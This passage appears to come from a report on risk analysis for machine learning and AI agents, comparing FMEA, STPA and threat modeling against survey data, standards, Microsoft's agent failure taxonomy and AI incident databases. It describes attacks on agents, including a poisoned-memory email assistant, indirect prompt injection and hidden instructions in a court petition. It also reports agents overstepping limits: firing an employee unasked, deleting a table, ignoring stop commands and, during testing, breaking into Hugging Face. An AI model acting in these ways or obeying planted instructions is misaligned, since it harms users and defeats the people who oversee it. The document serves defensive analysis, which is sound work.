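Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) and found that few were equipped to defend an ML system. At each organization, they spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person in charge of security, who were sometimes the same person. Three organizations secured their ML systems, and 22 said they lacked the right tools. The other three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction gives the number without the right tools as 25 of 28, which is correct only if the three government bodies also lacked them. Five organizations had working knowledge of attacks on ML, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

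Many of the people interviewed thought security was someone else's job. Security analysts expected free ML libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to have already been proven against attacks, because large companies publish them. Ten organizations rented ML as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. But a provider that tests its own model can't know that a customer will retrain it on photographs from strangers' cars.

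The sample probably made the situation look better than it was, since 22 of the 28 organizations worked in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government, where security matters more than usual. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked which of 11 attacks would hurt most, but did not ask about accidents. Ten organizations chose poisoning. None chose attacks on physical objects, which the researchers suggest was because the organizations had no products like cars or drones.

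Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but most of their descriptions were of something other than an attack on ML:

| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion or poisoning | 5 |
| Data breach or privacy problem | 6 |
| Ordinary attack, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
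| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Even the five replies in the first row may include accidents. Two described self-driving cars whose image recognition errors led to dangerous path planning, and the respondents doubted that the errors were deliberate. The most detailed reply described people hired to label training data, who feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work. Another apparent poisoning, described later in the questionnaire, turned out to be an accident. A badly configured filter had made one family of malware so common in the training data that the new model did worse than the old one.

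A problem with the filter and a problem with the labelers would both show up as a worse model, but an FMEA would be more likely to find the first and a threat model the second. Grosse and colleagues conclude that their respondents conflated safety and security. This confusion matters because a company that blames a saboteur for a faulty filter will tighten its access rules and leave the filter in place.

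The five replies are 3.6% of the sample, or 2.2% without the two doubtful car cases. If respondents noticed only one attack in three, a rate assumed here for illustration, the true share would be 10.8%. A survey can't narrow this range, because respondents can only report attacks they noticed.

Self-reports have other weaknesses. Nine people declined to take part after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, had never encountered the problem or considered it irrelevant to their work. The sample therefore probably leans toward people already interested in the problem. The questionnaire also included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern, so a high rating may reflect a worrying description as much as an actual danger.

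Better records of incidents would help, but Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, found that there were still no practical standards for reporting AI security incidents, even though laws requiring such reports were on the way. They propose a taxonomy for recording who was affected and which security measures might help.

### Who can reach the data and the model

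A threat model depends on what an outsider can reach. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked directly with AI between April and July 2023. Outsiders could query 39.5% of the respondents' systems. The model was public in 7.7% of cases and the training data in 6.6%. Evasion by an attacker who knows the model's weights would have been possible for only 4.1% of the systems, while an attacker without the weights could have tried it on 34.6%.

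The survey also compared the number of queries that outsiders can send with the number that published attacks need:

| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Papers on evasion without the weights | Papers on model theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | – | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
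| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume too much in the attacker's favor. Few systems have a query limit in the range where most published attacks fall. However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher or absent, so about 24% of the systems would allow it. For a team analyzing its own system, the average across systems matters less than whether the team has set a limit.

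The assumptions about poisoning look more generous to the attacker. Most of the papers on poisoning let the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Fewer than 10.7% of the respondents took that share of their data from public sources, and 30.3% took none. Even these figures overstate the attacker's reach, since a company that collects a fifth of its photographs from the web does not get them all from one person. An attacker may find it easier to hide a backdoor in a third-party model before a company downloads it. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) trained such models further on their own data.

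Respondents' knowledge of AI security made no difference to how open their systems were, but it does seem to go with greater concern. In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues found that people who knew more about attacks on ML were more worried about individual attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link for people with a background in security, but not for those with a background in ML.

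The 2026 result is fragile, because the survey had only 12 participants, recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni board. Kakkad and colleagues tested six kinds of background, and a p-value below 0.05 counted as a link:

| Background | Education | Work experience |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| Machine learning | 0.101 | 0.056 |
| Privacy | 0.06 | 0.001 |

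If none of the six backgrounds had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false link would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.008 (0.05 / 6). Only work experience in privacy passes that threshold, but the paper's text contradicts its table on this result, reporting a link with education and none with work. The difference between the p-values for security work (0.035) and ML work (0.056) is far too small to show that one background matters and the other doesn't.

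It is therefore hard to say how much practice has improved since 2020. The early interviews counted organizations, whereas the later surveys counted individuals who had chosen to take part. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still describes practitioners' awareness as low, but it relies on earlier studies. In one of these, by Boenisch and colleagues, almost two-thirds of the practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks they were asked about. The largest survey dates from mid-2023 and left out people who only used products such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about agents. None of these results gives a reliable estimate of the share of organizations that do threat modeling, or of the share that combine it with FMEA.

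### First reactions to FMEA and STPA

The best evidence on the safety side is the interview study by Rismani and colleagues, which covers social and ethical risks such as unfair treatment of some groups. Between June and August 2022, they spoke to 30 people whose jobs at six companies involved assessing such risks. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers.

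Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but the work was not fully systematic. Participants usually began by listing possible harms, drawing on published research and brainstorming about best and worst cases. Engineers designed and ran new tests for every project, such as comparing a model's accuracy across groups of people. Managers questioned product teams about their methods. Participants did not share a definition of risk. One product manager said that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure, a difference that also separates STPA from FMEA.

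None of the participants had expertise in safety engineering. Rismani and colleagues explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tire for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten. These were the main reactions:

| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Clear order of steps; resembles exercises that some teams already do | Starts with the people affected and what they could lose; shows how systems interact |
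| Obstacles | No systematic way to consider how people interact with the system | Unfamiliar; needs more training and more cooperation between teams |
| Shared obstacles | Hard to apply inside a model or to a model with many possible uses | Same |

The participants also doubted they could supply the scores. One researcher said that nobody knows whether some future harms are 10% or 90% likely. Both figures would score 10 on the occurrence scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, so the table would hide the uncertainty. Another researcher pointed out that a large model has no clear internal boundaries between functions. A team can still list the functions of the product around the model, as several participants suggested for a food-logging feature.

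Incentives may be a bigger obstacle than either method's design. Companies reward product teams for launches, and a risk assessment can delay one. Some reviews were optional, and reviewers could not always make a product team act on the results. One product manager did not know whether researchers or product managers at the company were responsible for checking that a test dataset was representative. In the 2020 security interviews, by contrast, organizations passed responsibility to their suppliers. An FMEA requires a named person for each action, but this would help with unclear responsibility within a company only if that person also had the authority to delay a launch.

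These were first impressions, and the participants had never used the methods on their own systems. Their positive comments show that people in such jobs want more structure. The later analysis of image generators, by some of the same researchers, is better evidence of what the methods produce.

### Rules that cover both kinds of failure

Article 15 of the EU AI Act deals with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. The fourth paragraph requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The fifth requires resilience against unauthorized people who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. It mentions poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, and attacks on confidentiality. Neither paragraph prescribes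 a method of analysis, so a company could use FMEA for the fourth and threat modeling for the fifth, or choose other methods.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), the EU has moved them to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The camera team would not have to follow Article 15 directly even then, because the Act leaves cars largely to the EU's own vehicle legislation.

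For cars, four documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divide up the work:

| Document | Subject | Camera example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | A memory fault changes the limit that the camera reports |
| ISO 21448 | Danger from a function that works as designed | The camera correctly reads a sign meant for the exit lane |
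| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors and weaknesses of AI components | The classifier has seen too few snowy signs |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on the car's electronics and software | Someone installs altered model weights |

The first three concern accidents. ISO 21448 covers cases like the exit-lane sign, but it offers no way to rank the risks or choose remedies, according to *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025) by VDA, the German car industry association. A team therefore needs another method, such as FMEA, for those steps.

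The VDA's non-binding guide from November 2025 covers software in cars and explicitly includes AI models. It describes 15 methods, among them FMEA, STPA, fault trees, and threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the car industry's form of threat modeling. The guide recommends combining methods but does not join FMEA and TARA into one procedure. Its flow chart for safety-related projects includes FMEA and fault trees but no step for TARA.

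One of the guide's examples happens to be traffic sign recognition. The analysis rates how critical each aspect of the function is, so that the team knows where a later FMEA or threat model should go into detail. Some of the entries are:

| Aspect | Concern | Criticality | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an error | A misread sign can lead to speeding | High | High |
| Robustness | Poor light, dirt and bad weather | High | High |
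| Cybersecurity | Tampering with camera data or software | Medium | Medium |
| Backup | Map data and signals from outside the car | Medium | High |

Starting both analyses from one table is sensible because they then share the same description of the function and its consequences. But the cybersecurity row suggests a hacked camera, and a team that reads it literally could overlook stickers on signs. The guide does not explain why tampering rates only "medium" when a misread sign rates "high".

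Another example shows why attacks need a separate analysis. In a table for a phone app that unlocks a car, VDA lists "software bug" and "tampering" as causes of the same failure, a wrong signal that opens the door. The only remedy it lists for both is authentication and encryption. That should stop a stranger from sending the signal, but a bug would make the genuine app send an authenticated and encrypted signal at the wrong time.

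The other example is an event tree that traces a software update for a safety-critical part such as the brakes through four steps:

P(success) = 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.999 ≈ 0.983

The factors are the chances that the download, the checksum verification, the installation and the restart succeed. The figures are illustrative, and VDA acknowledges that reliable failure probabilities for software don't exist. If an attacker replaced both the update and its checksum on the manufacturer's server, all four steps could still succeed, and the result would be classified as a success in the tree. As with Alice's message, the checksum protects only against accidental changes. A TARA of the same update would lead the team to consider a digital signature.

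### Passing findings between teams

A safety team and a security team can each do good work and still miss a problem if neither sees the other's results. In the VDA guide, the link between them runs through the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which car makers do under ISO 26262. A HARA rates each hazard by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and by whether the driver could still prevent harm. For the camera, the exchange could go like this:

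1. The safety team does the HARA and lists the hazard "car speeds through a residential street".
2. The security team takes the completed HARA as an input to its TARA. It uses the hazard to judge how much damage altered model weights could do, and separately rates how difficult the attack would be.
3. The TARA reveals something that the HARA does not cover. For example, an attacker on the update server could make thousands of cars misread signs on the same morning.
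4. The safety team adds the missing hazard to the HARA, and both teams check the resulting requirements.

VDA explicitly asks for the last step and describes the two analyses as closely meshed. The guide links FMEA less directly, by telling teams to consider relevant risks from an earlier HARA, TARA or system FMEA when they begin a new analysis. The threat from the update server could therefore also be listed as a cause in the classifier's FMEA. But nobody is assigned to make that transfer, and a team that starts from last year's FMEA could easily skip it.

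The two sides also work to different schedules. An FMEA is complete once the team has assessed every relevant function and dealt with the open risks. VDA calls the TARA a "living analysis" that continues as new threats appear, and wants teams to review it after software updates, design changes and new connections. News of a weakness discovered two years after launch therefore has to reach a safety team that may have moved on to another car.

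Suppliers add another handover. In one of the guide's examples, the supplier of a control unit analyzed only what happens if its unit fails to send data, so the car maker still has to work out what happens if other companies' units send wrong data. VDA recommends that the supplier state the assumptions behind its analysis and that the car maker compare them with the actual car. For a purchased sign classifier, one assumption might be that nobody outside the supplier can add training photographs. The car maker would need to know this before collecting photographs from customers. Suppliers may hesitate to share such details because a risk analysis can contain trade secrets.

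In medical devices, the two teams also use different scales. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration, in its 2023 guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices, tells manufacturers to rate security risks by exploitability instead of probability, because past data and models cannot predict how likely an attack is. Safety risk works differently. ISO 14971, the standard for risk management of medical devices, defines risk by the severity of harm and its probability, which a team can split in two:

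P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that a dangerous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose a security team finds that someone on the hospital's network could alter scans so that a model misses lesions. The finding also belongs in the safety file, because a patient could go untreated. The safety team can estimate P₂ by testing how often physicians overlook a lesion that the model failed to mark. If they overlook 5% of these lesions, P₂ is 0.05. But the security team can't supply P₁, because a rating like "easy to exploit" doesn't show how often an attack will happen.

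The team could set P₁ to 1 and record the result, 0.05, as the probability of harm once an attack has happened. As with the sticker's score, it could then compare this figure only with those for other attacks. The team could also decide that any easily exploitable weakness with severe consequences needs a remedy, whatever its rank.

Teams also have to pass findings in the other direction, because under the same guidance manufacturers should make sure that controls for one kind of risk don't create new risks of the other kind. A login that locks after three wrong passwords keeps intruders out of an infusion pump, but it could also keep out a nurse in an emergency. The security team would record the lock as a defense, but the safety team would have to add "nurse cannot change the dose" to its FMEA. The safety team might also ask for an emergency override, which the security team would then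 have to review.

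## Evidence from deployed AI agents and incident records

Teams estimating how often an AI agent will fail or be attacked can now consult some records. Companies publish findings from red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, and public databases collect reports of harm.

### A forecast of how agents could fail

In April 2025, Microsoft released a taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents as a successor to its 2019 list for ML. The accompanying whitepaper, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025), describes the work as an FMEA of current and future agents. The team interviewed outside developers and consulted research, security and responsible AI groups within the company. They then tried to make existing agents fail, and reviewed code and threat models.

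Microsoft's announcement gives a different order, in which the red team first cataloged failures from its own tests, other groups in the company then vetted the list, and the outside interviews came last. The order affects how much the interviews count as an independent check, because outsiders interviewed at the start could influence what the team looked for, whereas those interviewed at the end would mostly comment on a finished list.

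Instead of listing the functions of a system's parts, Bryan and colleagues started from five abilities that agents tend to have: making their own decisions, observing their environment, acting on it, remembering, and working with other agents. They sorted the resulting 27 failure modes into a grid:

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | 4, such as an organization forgetting how to do work it has given to agents | 6, such as a malicious agent posing as a trusted one |
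| **Existing** | 7, such as hallucinations | 10, such as memory poisoning |

A failure mode is novel if it occurs only in agents, and existing if it also occurs in other AI systems but matters more in agents. Microsoft defines security failures as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures as those that affect the responsible use of AI, often by harming users or society.

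These definitions concern results, so the columns don't quite separate attacks from accidents. Someone acts in bad faith in 14 of the 16 sample scenarios under security, but the other two have no attacker. In one of those two, which Bryan and colleagues classify as excessive agency, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee and the agent fires the employee. Under safety, they list an agent that deletes a whole database table when the user wanted to remove one record. Both agents took a drastic step that nobody had requested, yet a company that gave each column to a different team would have different teams handling the two cases.

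Each novel failure mode has an entry with five fields. This one concerns agents that serve several people at once:

| Field | Entry, in short | Closest FMEA column |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The agent has to balance priorities, and bias in the model favors some users | Failure mode and cause |
| Potential impact | Depends on the system | Effect |
| Potential effects | Harm to users, loss of trust, incorrect decisions | Effect |
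| Systems where it is likely | Agents without explicit rules for setting priorities | Cause |
| Sample scenario | A scheduling agent favors U.S. staff, so colleagues elsewhere get worse working hours | None |

Entries for existing failure modes are shorter, with a description, a reason why the risk is greater in agents, and a scenario.

The entries lack much of a standard FMEA, including severity, occurrence and detection scores, an RPN, a list of current controls, and actions assigned to a person. The whitepaper does recommend countermeasures, but in seven general areas such as identity and logging. Some of this was unavoidable, because nobody can score how often a failure happens in agents in general. But the descriptions of effects are also so general that all six novel security failures have the same six effects, and a team could not use them to decide which failure to address first.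 The closest thing to a ranking is a remark that indirect prompt injection is potentially the most significant failure mode.

Bryan and colleagues therefore completed roughly the first half of an FMEA. A team could use their list of failure modes but would have to work out the effects, controls and scores for its own agent.

### An assistant with a poisoned memory

In an experiment described in the whitepaper, Bryan and colleagues planted a malicious instruction in the memory of an email assistant built on GPT-4o. They then sent it 30 test emails, 10 of which were relevant to the instruction. The attack succeeded for 4 of those 10. For the other 6, the assistant replied without consulting its memory. When they told the assistant to consult its memory before replying, the attack's success rate rose to over 80%.

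Ten emails are too few for a precise estimate. If each counts as an independent trial, four successes would fit a true rate from about 17% to 69%. The increase is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, because Bryan and colleagues observed that it came from the assistant now checking its memory before every reply. The percentages describe one test system with a model more than two years old, so they shouldn't serve as occurrence scores for a current agent.

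The experiment is a useful example of a fix that reduces one risk and increases another. An FMEA of the assistant might well include the failure mode "replies without consulting memory", which causes the assistant to overlook something it should know. The obvious remedy would be to tell the assistant to check its memory, but that change roughly doubled the attack's success rate. A threat model of the memory would lead to a different remedy, such as Microsoft's recommendation to require outside authentication or validation before the assistant stores anything. The team would probably need both changes, with the memory protected first, because an assistant that consults an unprotected memory more reliably is easier to misuse.

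The poisoned assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so a test with ordinary mail would have shown nothing wrong. An FMEA team should give the planted memory a high detection score.

### What a year of red teaming added

The second version of Microsoft's taxonomy came out in June 2026 and adds seven failure modes. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the first version was largely a forecast, while the second draws on 12 months of red teaming against deployed agents. The last column of the table below, which is not from Microsoft, describes an accident that could have a similar result.

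| Addition | What goes wrong | Similar accident |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | An outside component contains instructions that change the agent's behavior | A tool's description is out of date |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent to another goal | The agent misunderstands the task |
| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent claims permissions it lacks, and a coordinating agent believes it | A bug makes an agent report the wrong permissions |
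| Visual attack | Something on a screen looks harmless to people but contains instructions for an agent | The agent misreads a cluttered screen |
| Session contamination | Information planted early in a session biases later steps | An early mistake biases later steps |
| Plugin abuse | A malicious server exploits the trust built into a connection standard | A faulty server returns incorrect data |
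| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals how it works, which helps an attacker | An error message reveals the same details |

All seven are security failures, although the accidents in the last column are just as easy to imagine. Microsoft doesn't explain why, but it is probably because the evidence comes from red teams. A red team tries to achieve something an attacker would want, so it has little reason to record an agent that misreads a screen without an attacker's involvement. Some of the safety failures in the first version also develop too slowly to appear in a test. For example, it may take years for a company's staff to lose the ability to keep its accounts.

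Microsoft's other reasons for the update also come mainly from security. They include the spread of agents that operate a computer through its screen and of OpenClaw, the agent that Van hamme and colleagues analyzed in MATRA. Another is the growth of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. In 2025, software related to MCP accounted for 99 entries in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities.

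The first version may also have left less need for new safety entries. It already included "hallucinations" and "misinterpretation of instructions", and a team could record an early mistake that biases later steps under either one. The seven additions therefore don't show that attacks on agents became more common than accidents during the year.

Microsoft's figures on OpenClaw include attacks, mistakes, and vulnerabilities that may never be exploited. An audit soon after the launch identified 512 vulnerabilities. More than 1,800 exposed installations leaked passwords or access keys within the first week, and the marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons. Only the malicious add-ons are direct evidence of active attackers. Many of the exposed installations were probably mistakes by their owners. An FMEA could list that mistake as "installation is reachable from the internet", and a threat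 model could use it as the first step of an attack.

Microsoft reports that its red teamers exploited weaknesses in human approval, the step at which a person confirms an agent's action, more consistently than any other failure mode. They also observed indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning at "high frequency", often in combination. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests, systems or attempts, so "high frequency" could refer to the share of tests in which an attack worked or the share of attempts. If each test included 1,000 attempts and one succeeded, the attack would have worked in 100% of tests but only 0.1% of attempts, which would score 10 and 4 on the radiotherapy scale for occurrence.

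Microsoft also writes that the red teaming confirmed some of the first version's predictions and "falsified others", but the announcement lists none that failed. Indirect prompt injection, the failure mode that Bryan and colleagues had singled out, remained the most reliable way into an agent, so that prediction held up. None of the six security failures labeled as novel in the first version appear in the main findings. These weren't necessarily the failed predictions, since the red team may have had few multi-agent systems to test.

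A list of the failed predictions would let other teams calculate the forecast's precision, as researchers did for the student teams. It would also show what Microsoft counts as a failed prediction. Most entries claim only that something could happen, and a red team's unsuccessful attempt doesn't rule it out.

In 2025, Bryan and colleagues presented the taxonomy as the result of an FMEA, and in 2026 Microsoft called it "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". To use it for threat modeling, developers go through the failure modes and ask whether each can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether a control would detect or prevent it. An FMEA team asks much the same questions when it fills in the columns for failure modes, causes and controls. The seven additions to the taxonomy affect a team's work more than the new label does, because they give the team more attacks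 to consider, though no more accidents.

### How incident records classify intent

Red teaming shows what skilled testers can make an agent do, while incident databases record what people have reported happening outside tests. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) contrasts these databases with vulnerability repositories, which list weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them.

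The AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, covers harms and near harms from AI in the real world. Its entries can have labels from several classification schemes, including these:

| Scheme | What it records |
|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | The harm, the people and organizations involved, the technology and the circumstances |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | The system's goal, its technology and the technical failure |
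| MIT causal taxonomy | Whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment |

According to the AI Incident Database, the second scheme covers the technical and process factors behind an incident, so it is the closest match to the cause column of an FMEA. The third has separate fields for who was responsible and whether they intended it.

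MITRE ATLAS, which is narrower, grew out of a 2020 project in which Microsoft, the research organization MITRE and 11 others cataloged security failures in AI systems. ATLAS sorts attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve and how, so it covers only deliberate attacks and leaves out accidental failures, such as those caused by mud on a road sign.

"Intentional" also has a broader meaning in the AI Incident Database than in a threat model of an ML system. If a scammer clones someone's voice to fake a kidnapping, the harm is intentional, but the voice software works correctly and nobody attacks it. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a Georgetown University study based on the database, divides intentional harm into harm by design, misuse of AI, and attacks on AI systems, and includes AI failures among the unintentional mechanisms. Only the attacks on AI systems correspond to the intentional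 failures in Microsoft's 2019 list, so a count of all "intentional" incidents would greatly overstate the number of such failures.

Agents that cause harm during tests are harder to classify. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no outside attacker directing them, according to OpenAI's "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026). In mid-November 2026, the AI Incident Database listed a related case, Incident 1828, in which a safety-testing firm was evaluating publicly available models when its agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organization.

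Someone classifying Incident 1828 under the MIT scheme could enter "AI" as responsible without naming an attacker. The timing and intent fields are less clear. The models were already on the market, but the event happened in a test, so "before deployment" and "after deployment" are both defensible. Whether "intentional" applies depends on whether an agent can intend anything. Two careful people could therefore label the event differently and place it in different columns of a chart.

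A small study gives some idea of how much classifiers disagree. In MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified 10 incidents from the database, and eight language models did the same. For severity, the researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a pair of ratings of 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as a pair of 2 and 3. The experts' kappa for severity was 0.31, so their disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. They were rating harm that had already happened, from the same reports, whereas Shebl's two hospital teams disagreed about future failures, which is perhaps more understandable.

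On the causal taxonomy, which includes intent, all eight models agreed with the experts' final labels more often than the experts had agreed with each other. This comparison favors the models, because the experts settled on the final labels together after discussing their differences. In a hypothetical case where the experts agreed on 70% of the labels and always settled the rest in favor of one of them, each would match the final labels 85% of the time on average. A model that matched 75% would exceed the experts' 70% agreement with each other but still do worse than the average expert. The researchers describe the study as a pilot and plan a larger one.

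### What recent counts show

The database gives each incident a number, so it is easy to see how quickly it grows. In earlier editions of his quarterly review, Atherton (2025) covered Incidents 1153 to 1253 and Atherton (2026) covered 1254 to 1361. The review for May to July 2026 begins at 1471, which gives the third row of this table:

| Period | New incidents |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
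| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |

By mid-November 2026, the numbers had reached 1828, which means another 210 in three and a half months. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 incidents from May to July by theme:

| Theme | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 |
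| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public institutions and civil rights | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Scams, political influence and sexual images make up 43% of the total. In most of these cases, people used working AI tools to harm other people. This misuse might not count as a failure in an FMEA or a threat model of the tool.

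The group on agents and cybersecurity is closer to the subject, but it also contains very different events. Going by their titles, which describe reports and allegations and not proven facts, nine of the 11 divide evenly:

| Someone attacked or tricked an AI system | Someone used AI against others | AI caused trouble without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A court petition in Brazil contained hidden instructions for an AI system | A group made phishing sites with Google's Gemini | An agent at Meta gave advice that exposed sensitive data to staff |
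| Attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support bot | A language model ran a ransomware attack | An OpenClaw agent tried to delete a user's emails despite commands to stop |
| A user got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens | An extortionist broke into a cloud account | An AI-assisted threat report led to the blocking of a company's websites |

An even split among nine events doesn't show how common each kind is. The table is more useful for finding gaps in an analysis. An FMEA team whose agent can delete emails might have a row for deleting the wrong ones, but none for a stop command that has no effect. The OpenClaw report could reveal the missing row, much as the hospital reports revealed the omitted doses.

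Some incidents match neither method well. In one, an uncrewed U.S. Navy vessel reportedly capsized a support boat after receiving a command by mistake. The vessel apparently followed the command correctly, so STPA would be the most natural way to anticipate the accident.

The 19 errors in formal records include many invented legal citations. An invented citation reaches a court only if a model produces it and the lawyer doesn't check it, which is the same AND gate as the missed lesion in the hospital example. These reports show that review by a professional can fail, but not how often, because nobody reports the citations that lawyers catch.

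### How a failure gets into the record

Growth in the database partly reflects what its editors looked for. Atherton explains that reports about AI-generated videos during an election in Kosovo led him to search for earlier cases there. At least 14 of the 25 political incidents in his table concern Kosovo, and without them the total for the quarter would have grown much less. He also added older incidents, including one from 2020, and warns readers not to treat the groups as measures of frequency. Several late-July events involving agents missed his cutoff, so the count for agents is incomplete even as a record of what people had reported by then.

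*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Because an incident has to pass all of them, the probabilities multiply. The figures below are invented for an accident and an attack:

| Filter | Robotaxi hits a cyclist | Someone poisons a company's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can detect the harm | 0.95 | 0.2 |
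| Someone recognizes AI as the cause | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A record exists and survives | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| The record reaches someone who reports it | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The database picks up the report | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The report fits the database's scope | 1 | 0.9 |
| **All six** | **0.45** | **0.002** |

If collisions and poisoning happened equally often, the database would contain about 200 collisions for every case of poisoning. More than one filter contributes to this difference. The bias also doesn't always favor accidents. An attack that steals $200,000 may make the news, while an agent that quietly books the wrong hotel rooms will not. Whether an incident is recorded depends more on its visibility than on its cause. Invented citations in court filings, for example, get noticed because the filings are public and judges and opposing lawyers read them closely. The same error in an internal memo would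 probably leave no trace.

Incident counts by company or country also lack a denominator. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists 39 incidents in the AI Incident Database for Tesla and 12 for Cruise, a former robotaxi operator. Cruise had far fewer cars, so its rate per mile could still have been higher. In another database, AIAAIC, 46.9% of the incidents come from the United States and 5.9% from China. These shares probably reflect which news the contributors read as much as where AI does harm.

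The definition of "AI incident" is unsettled. Three of the incidents that the 2025 paper cites may not qualify under some definitions, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes the term as fairly new and ambiguous.

Red teams have a similar bias because they choose where to look. Microsoft now tells them that testing for the seven new failure modes is mandatory. This is sensible, but the next year of red teaming will produce more evidence about those seven, whether or not real attackers exploit them. Accidents not on the list will again be found only by chance.

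It is tempting to combine the two sources, with success rates from red teams and case counts from databases. If R is the number of successful attacks in the database, p the success rate in tests, and r the share of successful attacks that reach the database, the number of attempts is:

N = R / (p × r)

Suppose the database contains three successful attacks on a certain kind of agent, and the success rate in tests is 40%. If 45% of successful attacks are reported, there were about 17 attempts. If only 0.2% are reported, there were 3,750. Nobody knows the reporting rate, r, so the team learns almost nothing about the number of attempts from this calculation. The calculation also assumes that real attackers are as skilled as the red team.

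More complete incident reports would help identify the causes of failures, even if they didn't show how often failures occur. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that databases contain only what people have made public or submitted voluntarily. It cites a draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, under which companies would give authorities a root cause analysis of a serious incident and the chain of events that led to it. An FMEA team could use the root causes to add rows to its table, and a security team could use the chain of events to draw a threat path. But other companies could use the reports only if they had access to them, and authorities may not share them.

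A company's own logs are its best source for how often failures and attacks occur. The developer of a booking agent can count how many database commands the agent wrote in a month and how many of them someone had to undo. Dividing the second number by the first gives an occurrence rate for mistakes that someone noticed. The same logs may show how many incoming emails contained instructions aimed at the agent, though this count would be a minimum because the company can only count the instructions it recognizes.
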